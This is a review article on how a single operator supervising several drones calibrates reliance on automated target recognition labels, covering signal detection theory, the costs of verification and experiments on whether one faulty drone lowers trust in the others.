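# Calibrated Reliance on Automated Target Recognition When One Person Supervises Several Drones

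## How one person supervises several drones and checks their target identifications

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft but sometimes a submarine or ground robot. Most carry cameras or other sensors, which can produce far more images than one person can study. Automated target recognition (ATR) software processes the images first. It finds or classifies objects and reports a label, such as "enemy", "friendly" or "mine". The operator supervises the drones and accepts or overrules the labels.

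Armed forces want one operator to look after several drones, mainly so that they need fewer people. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) called this desirable but warned that operators may rely too heavily on the automation and lose track of the wider situation. Engineers call the arrangement supervisory control. The operator plans the mission, instructs the drones, monitors them, steps in when something goes wrong and learns from the result.

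The software's labels are sometimes wrong. Operators can catch some of the errors by verification, which means looking at the underlying image before accepting or rejecting a label, but this takes time that the other drones also need. Acting on a label without looking at the image is called reliance. An operator who verified every label would fall behind, but without any verification, all of the software's mistakes would be passed on. Calibrated reliance means relying more on labels when the drone and the label are actually more reliable, and less when they are not.

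### From the object to the decision

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, simulated a mission with four drones whose ATR sorted targets into enemy and friendly. In such a mission, a drone reaches an object and takes an image, and the software assigns a label that appears on the operator's screen. The operator can accept the label immediately, or open and study the image before accepting or overruling the label. The operator then turns to the next drone.

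How designers divide authority between the operator and the automation determines what happens when the operator does nothing. Under management by consent, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the automation acts only after the operator explicitly approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action, so an operator who is busy elsewhere in effect accepts the automation's target label.

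*Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling*, by Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings, treats the operator much as a factory planner treats a single machine. Images become available at different times, each takes some time to search, and each earns a reward if the search succeeds. The operator can search only one image at a time and cannot stop partway through, so the other drones loiter over their objects until their turn comes.

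Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009) define the terms for this time budget in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on a drone to bring it back to good performance. Neglect time is how long the drone then performs acceptably alone. Switching time is how long the operator takes to choose the next drone and get oriented to it, and wait time is how long a drone stays in a degraded state before the operator gets to it. Interaction time and neglect time can be used to estimate the fan-out, the largest number of drones one person can manage. If a drone runs alone for a time NT and then needs attention for a time IT, the operator can serve about NT/IT others while it runs alone, so the fan-out is roughly NT/IT + 1.

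Opening images to verify targets lengthens the interaction time, so an operator who opens more of them can manage fewer drones. The estimate is also optimistic because it leaves out the effect of switching between tasks. People respond more slowly and make more errors just after a switch, and Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated robot game in which switching added several seconds. The time needed for each check therefore includes both opening the image and reorienting to the next drone.

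### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe a detector's errors. When one class of object, such as enemy vehicles or mines, is defined as the target, each of the detector's reports has one of four outcomes.

| | Software reports a target | Software reports no target |
|---|---|---|
| Target present | Hit | Miss |
| Target absent | False alarm | Correct rejection |

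The hit rate H is the share of real targets that the software reports. The false-alarm rate F is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets. Neither rate alone shows how accurate the software is, since labelling everything "enemy" would give it a perfect hit rate.

The theory assumes that the detector gives each object a score, higher for things that look more like targets, and reports a target whenever the score passes a threshold. Real targets score higher on average, but the two sets of scores overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. Two numbers summarise the result:

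d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The first number, d′, is sensitivity: how far apart the scores of targets and non-targets lie, if both follow normal curves of equal width. The second, c, is response bias: how far the threshold sits from the midpoint between the two curves. A negative c means a liberal detector, one that reports targets readily, and a positive c means a cautious one. (Some papers print this quantity as β, a symbol that more often stands for a ratio of likelihoods.)

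Better software raises d′, whereas moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms or the reverse. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used this in a simulated mine hunt with sonar images from an uncrewed submarine. They doubled the software's false alarms and cut its misses to match, so that the bias changed but d′ and the overall share of correct reports stayed the same. According to Knocton and colleagues, designers of mine-hunting software tend to choose a liberal threshold because a missed mine can lead to the loss of a ship. The settings of systems in service are secret.

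An operator looking at a label needs a different number again, because H and F start from the truth and the operator starts from the report. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a target is present when the software reports one. If targets make up a share p of all objects, then

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Similarly, the probability that no target is present when the software reports none is (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]. Both probabilities depend on p, so the same software's alarms are less trustworthy where targets are rare. Overall reliability, the share of all reports that are correct, is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F), and it can be high even when one label is much less reliable than the other. A drone may be nearly always right when it reports "friendly" and often wrong when it reports "enemy". An operator given only that drone's overall reliability would check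 both labels equally, and so check "friendly" reports too often and "enemy" reports too rarely.

Even a positive predictive value (PPV) is an average over many cases. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, point out that a tested accuracy of 99% does not help a supervisor decide whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the system gets wrong. It also does not show whether the present case resembles those in the test.

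### Trust, reliance and how experimenters measure them

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, though the two mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, whereas reliance is behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and circumstances limit how far the person can act on that intention. An operator who distrusts a drone may still accept its labels because three other drones are waiting, or may check the labels of a trusted drone because the image is already open.

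The gap also appears when people know that an aid is better than they are. Chen and colleagues report an experiment in which 84% of participants used a target-detection aid too little despite knowing this. The proposed explanation is that they wanted to keep control of the decision. It is not clear that more information about the aid's reliability would have helped them.

Lee and See also divide appropriate trust into calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, so an operator who rates an excellent drone and a mediocre one almost alike has poor resolution. Temporal specificity means that trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, such as when a drone flies into fog. Functional specificity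 means that trust is specific to a particular component. An operator may judge each drone by its own record (component-specific trust) or judge all of them as one unit (system-wide trust). Chung and Yang (2026) found that people differ in how much one agent affects their view of another.

The corresponding failures in behaviour are overreliance, where the operator accepts labels they should have checked, and underreliance, where the operator checks or rejects labels they should have accepted. Older papers often call these misuse and disuse.

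Experimenters measure trust by asking. Participants rate each drone, or fill in a questionnaire after a block of trials. For reliance there are several measures, and they can disagree:

- The share of labels verified is the most direct, provided that opening the image is optional and costs something.
- Viewing time adds how thorough the check was, but a long look may only mean a blurred image.
- Agreement with the label is easy to record and hard to interpret. Someone who studies every image from a good drone will agree with nearly all its labels, and so will someone who never looks.
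- Gaze shows where attention went even when the operator pressed nothing. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye movements in this way to study how far pilots depended on a faulty monitor of their drone's systems.

Walliser and colleagues recorded accuracy, trust ratings, how likely people were to verify, and how long they spent verifying, so their data can show whether attitude and behaviour moved together. Many studies do not separate the two. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that much of the work on system performance defines or measures trust as reliance or compliance. When a study reports that "trust fell", readers should therefore check whether people gave lower ratings or opened more images.

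*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by its strategy. An operator who accepts a wrong label has failed by outcome, but may have done well by strategy if the drone was very reliable and nothing marked the label as doubtful. Calibrated reliance is a matter of strategy, so one bad result is weak evidence of whether an operator's reliance is calibrated.

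### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

In a mine hunt, the software draws a box around a suspicious object and otherwise shows nothing. The operator must decide whether to act on a box, and whether to leave the raw images unchecked when there is no box. The psychologist Joachim Meyer called acting on a box "compliance" and leaving the images unchecked "reliance". His use of "reliance" is narrower than the general one, which covers both responses.

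The operator needs to check the software's boxes when false alarms are common, and to search the unmarked images when misses are common. If the threshold is so liberal that the software misses almost nothing, many of its boxes will be wrong. The operator should then check each box before acting, but can safely ignore the unmarked images and give the time to other drones. If the threshold is cautious, a box probably marks a real target and the operator can act on it quickly, but the absence of a box is weak evidence that no target is there, so someone has to search the unmarked images. This takes more work than checking boxes because the search never ends.

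People partly behave this way. In the drone simulations that Chen and colleagues review, frequent false alarms reduced compliance and hurt the task the alarm was meant to support. Frequent misses led operators to look back at the raw data and hurt their other tasks. Some experiments found the two effects roughly independent, as Meyer's distinction suggests, but a later one found that false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance. The researchers attributed this to a general loss of trust. False alarms are also easier to notice, since a box around a bare patch of seabed is obviously wrong, whereas a miss goes unnoticed until somebody checks the data.

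Much of this evidence comes from monitors of engine and system failures, and it applies imperfectly to drones that label every object. A failure monitor gives no alert when it misses a failure. In the enemy-or-friendly task, labelling an enemy "friendly" is formally a miss, but the label still appears on the screen, so the operator can check it just like a false alarm.

### When looking pays

The simplest rule for overruling automation, which Chen and colleagues take from decision theory, is to intervene when one's own decision is more likely to be correct than the machine's. This rule ignores the time the operator spends making that decision, which must be taken into account when one person supervises several drones.

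Let r be the probability that the label is correct, and a the probability that the operator's decision is correct after looking. Let L be the loss from a wrong identification, t the seconds that a look takes, switching included, and k the cost of each second to the rest of the mission. Accepting the label unseen has an expected loss of (1 − r)L. Looking has an expected loss of (1 − a)L plus the time, kt. Looking pays when

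(a − r) × L > k × t

Checking a label is worthwhile only if the accuracy gained, multiplied by the harm an error would cause, exceeds the loss from spending those seconds on the check. Here r should be the reliability of this particular label from this particular drone, so for an alarm it is the positive predictive value (PPV).

An operator who looks at the drone's labels corrects some wrong ones but also overturns some right ones. If u is the chance of correcting a wrong label and v the chance of overturning a right one, the gain from looking is a − r = (1 − r)u − rv. When the drone is very reliable, few of its labels are wrong, so a slightly careless look can do more harm than good, even if the time it takes is ignored.

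Two recent papers on office work with AI, neither of them about drones, develop the same idea. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, set the value of checking equal to the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the check detects the error, times what a correction is worth, minus the cost of checking. They assume diminishing returns: the first moments of a check catch the obvious errors and later ones catch fewer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the wartime theory of search, in which the chance of finding an error within a time V is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If q is the error rate and G the amount saved by catching an error, with all costs counted in minutes, the best checking time is

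V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ/G

Checking is not worthwhile when a source's error rate is below q†. Above q†, checking time should grow with the logarithm of the error rate, and the errors that remain after checking make up a share q† of all answers, however high the source's error rate. When several drones have equally difficult images and equal stakes, the operator should therefore look longer at the labels from drones with higher error rates, until the remaining risk is the same for all the drones worth checking.

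In Lijo's model, an operator who thinks a drone errs less often than it does checks less, finishes sooner and lets more errors through, so speed alone is a poor sign that reliance is well calibrated. Underestimating the error rate severalfold also leads to a worse outcome in the model than overestimating it by the same factor.

In simulated missions with several drones, Bertuccelli and colleagues found that the probability of detecting a target fell as search time rose, whereas both papers assume that longer searches always find more targets. Some of that fall may come from hard images, which people search for longer and get wrong more often. The finding is still a reason to measure *a* for real operators instead of deriving it from a curve.

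The rule has some support as a description of how people behave. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and that some overreliance reflects this choice. If they are right, making images quicker to check will reduce overreliance more than telling operators to be more careful.

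The rule is a simplification. Its largest omission is that the operator can combine the label with the image instead of choosing between them. If the software and the operator make their errors independently, the best estimate of the log odds of a target is the prior log odds plus the weight of the label plus the weight of what the image shows. A faint shape that an accurate drone has labelled "enemy" is then more likely to be an enemy than the same shape without a label. So a should be the accuracy of the combined judgement, which can exceed that of the software or the operator alone. The benefit shrinks when the same fog or camouflage misleads both. People also do not combine the two sources reliably. In experiments that Chen and colleagues describe, participants who decided before they saw the software's answer stuck too much to their own view, and those who saw the image and the answer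 together relied too much on the software.

Attacking a friendly vehicle and letting an enemy pass cause different kinds of loss, so a single L is also too crude for these two errors. A careful version of the rule would give each label its own L. The value of a second of the operator's time, k, also changes with the queue. When Bertuccelli and colleagues computed the best order of searches for one operator, giving the operator more time sometimes removed a search from the plan, because the extra time allowed more valuable ones.

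Finally, the rule treats each label as if it were the last. Operators rarely know r at the start, and checking labels is one way to learn it. A check that isn't worth making for the current label alone may therefore still be worth making because it helps show which drone needs watching. Learning this way is slow when errors are rare. Lijo calculates that an operator needs about 3/q† consecutive checks with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below q†.

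## Four simulated drones, one of them unreliable

An operator who supervises several drones has to learn several error rates at once. The drones' labels appear one after another on the same screen, so remembering which drone made which mistake takes some effort. Psychologists began studying whether people make that effort before they tested it with drones, and the early results suggested that they do.

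In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. Participants could control each subsystem by hand or leave it to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed and the other two worked perfectly. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) cite these experiments in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* as the early evidence for component-specific trust, in which participants' trust in one subsystem could change while their trust in the others stayed the same.

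Most later experiments instead supported system-wide trust. The usual sign is the pull-down effect, in which people lose trust in the unreliable aid and, to a lesser degree, in the reliable ones beside it. Lopez and colleagues apply the terms strictly. If one aid's performance affects trust in another at all, they count it as system-wide trust, even if people clearly rate the faulty aid lowest. A participant can therefore trust four drones to different degrees and still show a pull-down effect.

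A weighted average makes the range between the two strategies easier to see. Suppose that trust is simply an estimate of reliability. Let Rᵢ be drone i's own record, R̄ the average record of all the drones, and w the weight that the operator gives to the average:

Tᵢ = (1 − w)Rᵢ + wR̄

With w = 0 the operator judges each drone by its own record, and with w = 1 the operator gives all the drones the same rating. If one drone is right 70% of the time and the other three are always right, R̄ is 92.5%, and an operator with w = 0.5 would rate the reliable drones at about 96% and the faulty one at about 81%. These ratings are about 4 points too low for the reliable drones and 11 points too high for the faulty one. The name "pull-down effect" draws attention to the wasted checks on good drones, but merging the ratings can also leave an operator too trusting of the bad one.

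### From two gauges to eight

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) tested the two theories against each other. Their 36 participants did a pursuit-tracking task, a stand-in for flying a drone, while monitoring two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Keller and Rice concluded that participants combined their experience of both aids into one impression of reliability rather than evaluating each gauge separately.

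The pair also published a journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009, though some later authors give 2010). Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, report that each aid was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable and that participants could agree with it or ignore it. They also note two weaknesses. The sample was small and came from a single university, and with only two gauges the unreliable aid made up half of the system, which would make a low opinion of the whole system unsurprising.

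Rice and Geels therefore moved to four gauges in 2010, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one. They dropped the tracking task, leaving participants only the gauges to monitor, and made the faulty aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. The system-wide pattern persisted after all three changes. Dropping the tracking task matters most for explaining the pattern, because people might previously have merged the two aids only because tracking kept their hands and eyes busy.

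Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but participants' rates of agreement with the aids still followed a largely system-wide strategy. Agreement is usually hard to interpret, but it is easier when the aid is perfect, because every disagreement is then the participant's mistake. Some of those mistakes will simply be misreadings of a gauge, so the fair baseline is a group whose aids are all perfect.

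Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark increased the number of gauges to eight in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). Seven aids were always right. For some participants, the eighth was 70% reliable, and its errors were either false alarms or misses. The faulty aid still affected how people treated the other seven, and Rice and colleagues report that false alarms had the stronger effect. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) describe the same design in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. They add that false alarms did more damage on both of Meyer's measures, which are acting on an alarm and leaving the gauge alone when there was none. The match is so close that the two papers probably report one experiment rather than two independent confirmations.

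The effect appears with eight gauges as well as two, so it does not require half the system to be broken. The comparison is weaker evidence of how large the effect is. If people simply averaged the aids' records, one aid at 70% among otherwise perfect aids would lower the system's average by 15 points with two aids, 7.5 with four and 3.75 with eight. If trust in a system of eight fell by much more than 3.75 points, people would be judging the whole panel by its one bad aid instead of averaging. A smaller fall would mean that they judged the aids partly separately.

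### The drone experiment

An operator can take in a whole panel of small, similar gauges at a glance, but drones move, reach their targets at different times and send back pictures. In a September 2016 conference paper, Walliser and colleagues examined whether system-wide trust would persist in this more realistic setting. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), the final report on a grant from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, describes the method more fully.

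The paper and the grant report almost certainly describe the same experiment. Shaw was an author of both, and the grant began nine months before the paper came out. Both describe four simulated drones, one of them inaccurate, and software that labels targets "enemy" or "friendly", and both propose information about the drones' performance as the remedy. The abstract of the 2016 paper doesn't give the number of participants, so the match is based on the design.

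Shaw's team tested 161 students with the Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles (RESCHU), a desktop simulator. A map takes up most of the screen and shows the drones and targets as they move. A panel on the left shows information about the current drone, its imagery and the buttons for responding. Targets appeared at random and the drones flew to them without any input, so the students only had to respond to the labels, not plan routes.

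Before deciding, students could choose to open the photograph behind a label and view it for up to 2.5 seconds. They also rated their trust in each drone after the task.

Drone 1 was right only 70% of the time for some students and always right for the others. Drones 2, 3 and 4 were always right for everyone. Some students learned the drones' accuracy rates before they began and received feedback after every response, while the rest got neither. Each student was in only one of the four groups formed by combining these conditions, with about 40 people per group if the split was even.

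Shaw and his colleagues expected a single inaccurate drone to reduce trust and reliance equally for all four drones. They expected information to partly undo this, leaving higher trust ratings for the accurate drones than for drone 1. They also expected information to raise trust and reliance for all four drones when all four were perfect.

This design allows several comparisons, and each one answers a different question.

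| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Informed students: drone 1 faulty or perfect | Whether a faulty drone harms the others when people know which one it is |
| Uninformed students: drone 1 faulty or perfect | Whether it harms the others when people must find it themselves |
| Students with a faulty drone: informed or uninformed | Whether information helps people separate the drones |
| Within one group: drone 1 or drones 2–4 | Whether people treat the drones differently at all |

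### What the students did

Walliser and colleagues report in their abstract that participants who had both an inaccurate drone and performance information were less accurate and more likely to verify the software's label. These participants also spent more time on the images and rated the other drones as less trustworthy, although those drones were always correct. Shaw writes that information helped students match their trust to the drones' reliability, which seems to conflict with what a hurried reader could conclude from the abstract, that the information did the harm.

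The two statements rest on different comparisons. Shaw compares informed with uninformed students who all had a faulty drone, and the informed group was slightly more accurate. The abstract does not name its comparison group, but if both accounts describe the same data, that group cannot be the uninformed students with a faulty drone, because they were no more accurate than the informed students. Walliser and colleagues probably compared informed students who had a faulty drone with informed students whose drones were all perfect. This is compatible with how Lopez and colleagues read the paper. In their reading, feedback stopped participants from trusting every drone equally, but the unreliable drone still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

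So information reduced the problem but did not remove it. Shaw reports that uninformed students with a faulty drone trusted and verified all four drones about equally, even though one was wrong three times in ten and the other three were never wrong. Informed students did distinguish between the drones in their trust ratings, which is where information made the most difference.

The information made much less difference to performance. Students identified targets from drones 2, 3 and 4 significantly more accurately than targets from drone 1. This pattern was similar whether or not students had the information, with only a slight advantage for the informed group. Shaw first describes the results as better calibration of both performance and trust, but his later conclusion that the gain in trust did not translate into better performance fits them better.

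The four results in the abstract are not equally good evidence that distrust spread. Lower accuracy partly reflects the faulty drone's own errors. A student who accepted every label would score 100% with four perfect drones and 92.5% with one faulty drone. Verification and viewing time could also rise without any spread of distrust. A well-calibrated student would open no photographs when all four drones were known to be perfect, and a quarter of them when drone 1 was faulty. This would raise average verification by 25 percentage points and increase average viewing time. To show a pull-down effect in behaviour, one has to look at drones 2, 3 and 4 alone.

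The trust ratings pass that test, because the lower ratings reported in the abstract are explicitly for the drones that were always correct. The uninformed students' behaviour offers some support, since they checked all four drones at similar rates. But they need to be compared with uninformed students whose drones were all perfect. If both groups checked equally often, the faulty drone had no effect on checking, and the students supervising it had failed to notice that it was faulty.

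The size of these effects matters for any practical use, but Shaw's grant report describes the differences in words and bar charts, without effect sizes, and the abstract gives only their direction. An operator who opens two extra photographs in a hundred and one who opens forty would both count as "more likely to verify". *Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2023), a later journal article by the same three researchers, examines how common system-wide trust is and how to reduce it.

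Every informed student received both accuracy rates beforehand and feedback afterwards, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The two might work quite differently. A student given the rates knows where to look from the start, whereas feedback corrects a wrong impression only after the student has formed one. Knocton and colleagues found that telling participants a single recogniser's false-alarm rate can also shift their trust in it.

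The experiment also compares groups and collected trust ratings only at the end of the task, so it cannot trace how behaviour changed from one error to the next. A student who opened every photograph for a minute after drone 1's first mistake and then relaxed could have the same average as one who checked a little more often throughout. The difference matters to an operator because a short burst of checking might be a sensible way to find the faulty drone, while a permanent habit of checking all four would slow the operator for the rest of the mission.

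### What selective checking is worth

If an operator treats the four drones as one, the effect depends on how well people identify vehicles from the photographs. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator who opens a photograph gives the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the label, and that each drone visits the same number of targets.

| What the operator does | Drone 1 | Drones 2–4 | All targets | Photographs opened per 100 targets |
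|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 70% | 100% | 92.5% | 0 |
| Checks every label | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100 |
| Checks a quarter of labels at random | 75% | 97.5% | 91.9% | 25 |
| Checks only drone 1 | 90% | 100% | 97.5% | 25 |

Checking all four drones gives a worse result than checking none, because the operator corrects many of drone 1's errors but introduces new ones on the three drones that had none. Checking only drone 1 gives by far the best result, and the operator views only a quarter as many photographs. At 2.5 seconds per photograph, that takes at most about a minute per 100 targets instead of more than four.

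Checking only drone 1's labels raises accuracy by 5 points, while checking a quarter of all labels at random takes the same effort and lowers accuracy slightly. Both operators verify 25% of labels on average, so researchers can learn very little about calibrated reliance from the overall verification rate unless they break it down by drone.

Trusting all four drones equally, despite their different reliability, can lead an operator to check too little or too much. An operator who correctly estimates that the drones as a group are right 92.5% of the time, and who knows their own accuracy is 90%, sees no reason to check any of them, so all of drone 1's errors pass through. An operator who has seen drone 1 fail and now doubts every drone will check everything and do even worse.

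The ranking does not depend much on the invented 90%. Checking only drone 1 is the best of these policies for any human accuracy between 70% and 100%. Below 70%, the operator should accept everything, because even the faulty drone is then more accurate than the operator. Checking everything beats accepting everything only if human accuracy exceeds 92.5%.

People who look at a photograph have also seen the label, and they may be reluctant to overrule it without a good reason. A less crude assumption is therefore that they correct 90% of wrong labels but overturn only 2% of right ones. Checking everything then gives 97.4% accuracy, well above the 92.5% from accepting everything, and checking only drone 1 gives 98.9%. Checking the good drones now loses little accuracy, but it still takes the time to look at 75 needless photographs for every 100 targets, while other drones wait.

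This may help explain why better-calibrated trust ratings came with so little gain in accuracy. To correct a wrong label, a student who knew that drone 1 was unreliable still had to open its photographs and read them correctly within 2.5 seconds. If the photographs were hard to read, knowing which drone to check would help only a little, and if students checked drone 1 no more often than before, it would not help at all. Verification rates for each drone, together with students' accuracy on unlabeled photographs, would distinguish between these explanations.

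### Finding the faulty drone without being told

The uninformed students had a harder problem than the name "system-wide trust strategy" suggests, because they received no feedback. If they accepted a wrong label without looking at the photograph, they didn't find out. They could learn how reliable a drone was only by opening photographs and noticing when they disagreed with its labels, and they could be wrong themselves.

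We can use the operator's invented 90% accuracy to estimate how hard this is. If there are only two possible labels and errors are independent, the operator disagrees with a perfect drone on 10% of checks, always because the operator is wrong. The operator disagrees with drone 1 on 34% of checks, with only the drone wrong on 27% and only the operator wrong on 7%. On another 3%, both are wrong and therefore agree.

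If the operator checks five photographs from each drone, there is a 13% chance that drone 1 gets through its five without a disagreement, and a 79% chance that at least one of the three perfect drones appears to make a mistake. After these 20 checks, an attentive operator will often have seen apparent errors from two or three drones. A longer record eventually distinguishes drone 1 from the others, but an operator who concludes early on that all four are a bit unreliable is not being careless.

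For this reason, the uniform ratings from uninformed students are weak evidence that people prefer to judge drones as a group. These students may have been willing to judge each drone separately but lacked the evidence to do so. The lower ratings that informed students gave perfect drones are stronger evidence of that preference, because those students had been told the true rates and had feedback confirming them. The gauge experiments in which information did not restore separate judgements are further evidence of it.

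### When one drone's error is evidence about the others

In these experiments the reliable aids were independent of the faulty one, but outside a laboratory an operator often cannot assume that. Four drones of the same type may carry the same recognition software, so a mistake by one over snow is a reason to doubt all four over snow. Judging each drone separately is correct only if their errors have separate causes. Shaw similarly suggests that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only if the systems function differently. Lopez and colleagues mention a processing plant where safe operation requires every subsystem to work, so an operator should stop using all of them when one becomes unreliable.

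The same doubt applies to the surveys by Rice and colleagues, which are often taken as evidence that the effect is general. The researchers asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, an automation failure drops the oxygen masks and the pilot explains that there is no emergency. In the other, nothing goes wrong. Respondents then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video monitors, from −3 to +3. Another 120 people imagined a rental car, with or without a false low-fuel warning.

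Trust was lower after the failure in both surveys. The partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once other effects are set aside, was 0.37 for the aircraft and 0.33 for the car. These are large effects, but they average over all five devices, including the one that failed, so they do not isolate how much distrust spread to the other four. Rice and colleagues report that trust also fell for the devices that had not failed, and that it fell most among people who said they felt negative when automation fails. That feeling explained 21% of the variation in lost trust for the aircraft and 18% for the car. None of the other personal characteristics they tested, such as age, gender, income or experience with automation, predicted the loss.

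But the respondents knew nothing about the other devices. A passenger could reasonably infer that an airline that lets its oxygen masks malfunction may be careless about its landing gear too. The informed students in the drone experiment had no comparable reason for their distrust. The survey also measured only attitudes, and Rice and colleagues suggest that trained pilots might behave differently.

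In 2018, Kluck and colleagues tested whether people would judge four drones separately if the drones differed in colour, wing shape and size. According to Lopez and colleagues, both trust ratings and compliance remained system-wide, perhaps because participants noticed the differences but still thought of each aircraft as just another drone.

Lopez and colleagues ran an experiment with 82 students in a simulated smart home, where an automated system could adjust the lights in four rooms. Some students used one voice assistant for the whole house, and others used four assistants with different names and voices. Everything worked perfectly for the first 12 trials, but the living-room lighting failed 40% of the time over the next 48.

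With four voices, trust in the living-room system fell from 45 to 24 out of 100, and trust in the other rooms did not change significantly. With a single voice, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to about 65. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because ratings of the perfect rooms changed when only the living room had changed. However, a pull-down effect would have lowered those ratings. They acknowledge that students with one voice may simply have been learning how good the other rooms were. They cannot rule this out because the experiment had no group in which all four rooms stayed perfect. The number of voices also did not significantly change how often students used the automation. The drone experiment showed the same gap between ratings and behaviour.

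Averages over a group may also hide people who respond in opposite ways. When Chung and Yang studied how individuals evaluated one agent in the presence of another, they found that some people's ratings of the two moved together, some moved apart, and some showed no influence. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) reports that moving together was more common than moving apart. If the students in the drone experiment varied in the same way, the average pull-down would understate the problem for some of them and show a problem that others didn't have.

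Experience may also explain the conflict with Lee and Moray's early results. Lopez and colleagues note that most of these experiments give people about an hour or less with the system. They know of only three that ran over several days, two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in 2000. These three are among the few in which people judged each component by its own record.

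## Whether distrust spreads among fighter pilots, in pairs of drones and in swarms

The people who marked down accurate drones in the four-drone experiment were students using a desktop simulator. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues tested whether fighter pilots would do the same. In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (2024), they report that one faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the drones flying beside it.

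### Thirteen pilots in a cockpit simulator

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study of 13 experienced pilots, some retired and some still serving, who had flown fighters such as the F-16 and F-35. Each pilot supervised four drones in six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. The pilots watched for errors, reported odd behaviour and finally picked one drone to strike a ground target. One drone was faulty in four of the scenarios, and all the drones worked perfectly in the other two.

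Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides made while the experiment was still running, describe the fault. The drone lagged behind its place in the formation and then corrected itself. It did not misidentify anything. If the pilot failed to report the lag within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. The drones were called SNAKE or LION. In some scenarios all four had the same name, and in others there were two of each. (The slides list 16 pilots, three more than the published study.)

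After each scenario, the pilots named any drone that had made an error and rated how severe it was. They also used seven-point scales to rate how willing they would be to rely on each drone and how mentally demanding it was to use. Their choice of drone for the strike was the behavioural measure of trust.

Each pilot provided 24 observations, one for each of the four drones in six scenarios. Four were of a faulty drone, 12 were of good drones flying with a faulty one, and eight were of good drones in scenarios without a fault. A pull-down effect would lead pilots to trust the 12 good drones flying with a faulty one less than the eight in fault-free scenarios, but Lyons and his colleagues found no such significant difference. The faulty drone took significantly more mental effort than the reliable ones, and pilots reported less workload with drones they trusted more.

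The names SNAKE and LION, along with hints that the two types had different capabilities, made no detectable difference to the pilots' attitudes or behaviour. Lyons told Dolan that this surprised him, and that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care which type they were using. A simpler explanation is that the researchers introduced the two types to see whether variety would limit the spread of distrust, but detected no spread for it to limit.

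The strike choice is a poor test of whether distrust spreads. The pilot has to choose one of the four drones, so the choice depends on how the pilot ranks them. A pilot who trusts the faulty drone much less will choose one of the other three, whether trust in those three has fallen slightly or not at all. Only a pilot who saw no difference between the four drones would sometimes choose the faulty one. The evidence against distrust spreading partly to the other drones therefore comes almost entirely from the ratings.

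### What a null result from 13 pilots can show

Thirteen pilots produced 312 observations between them, but the number of pilots matters more than the number of observations. Take each pilot's average rating of the good drones in the faulty scenarios, and subtract their average rating in the fault-free ones. The standard error of the mean change across pilots is

SE = √[(σ²ₚ + σ²ᵣ) / N]

Here N is the number of pilots, σₚ is how much pilots truly differ in their reaction to a faulty drone, and σᵣ is the noise in each pilot's average. Running more scenarios per pilot reduces σᵣ but does not change σₚ.

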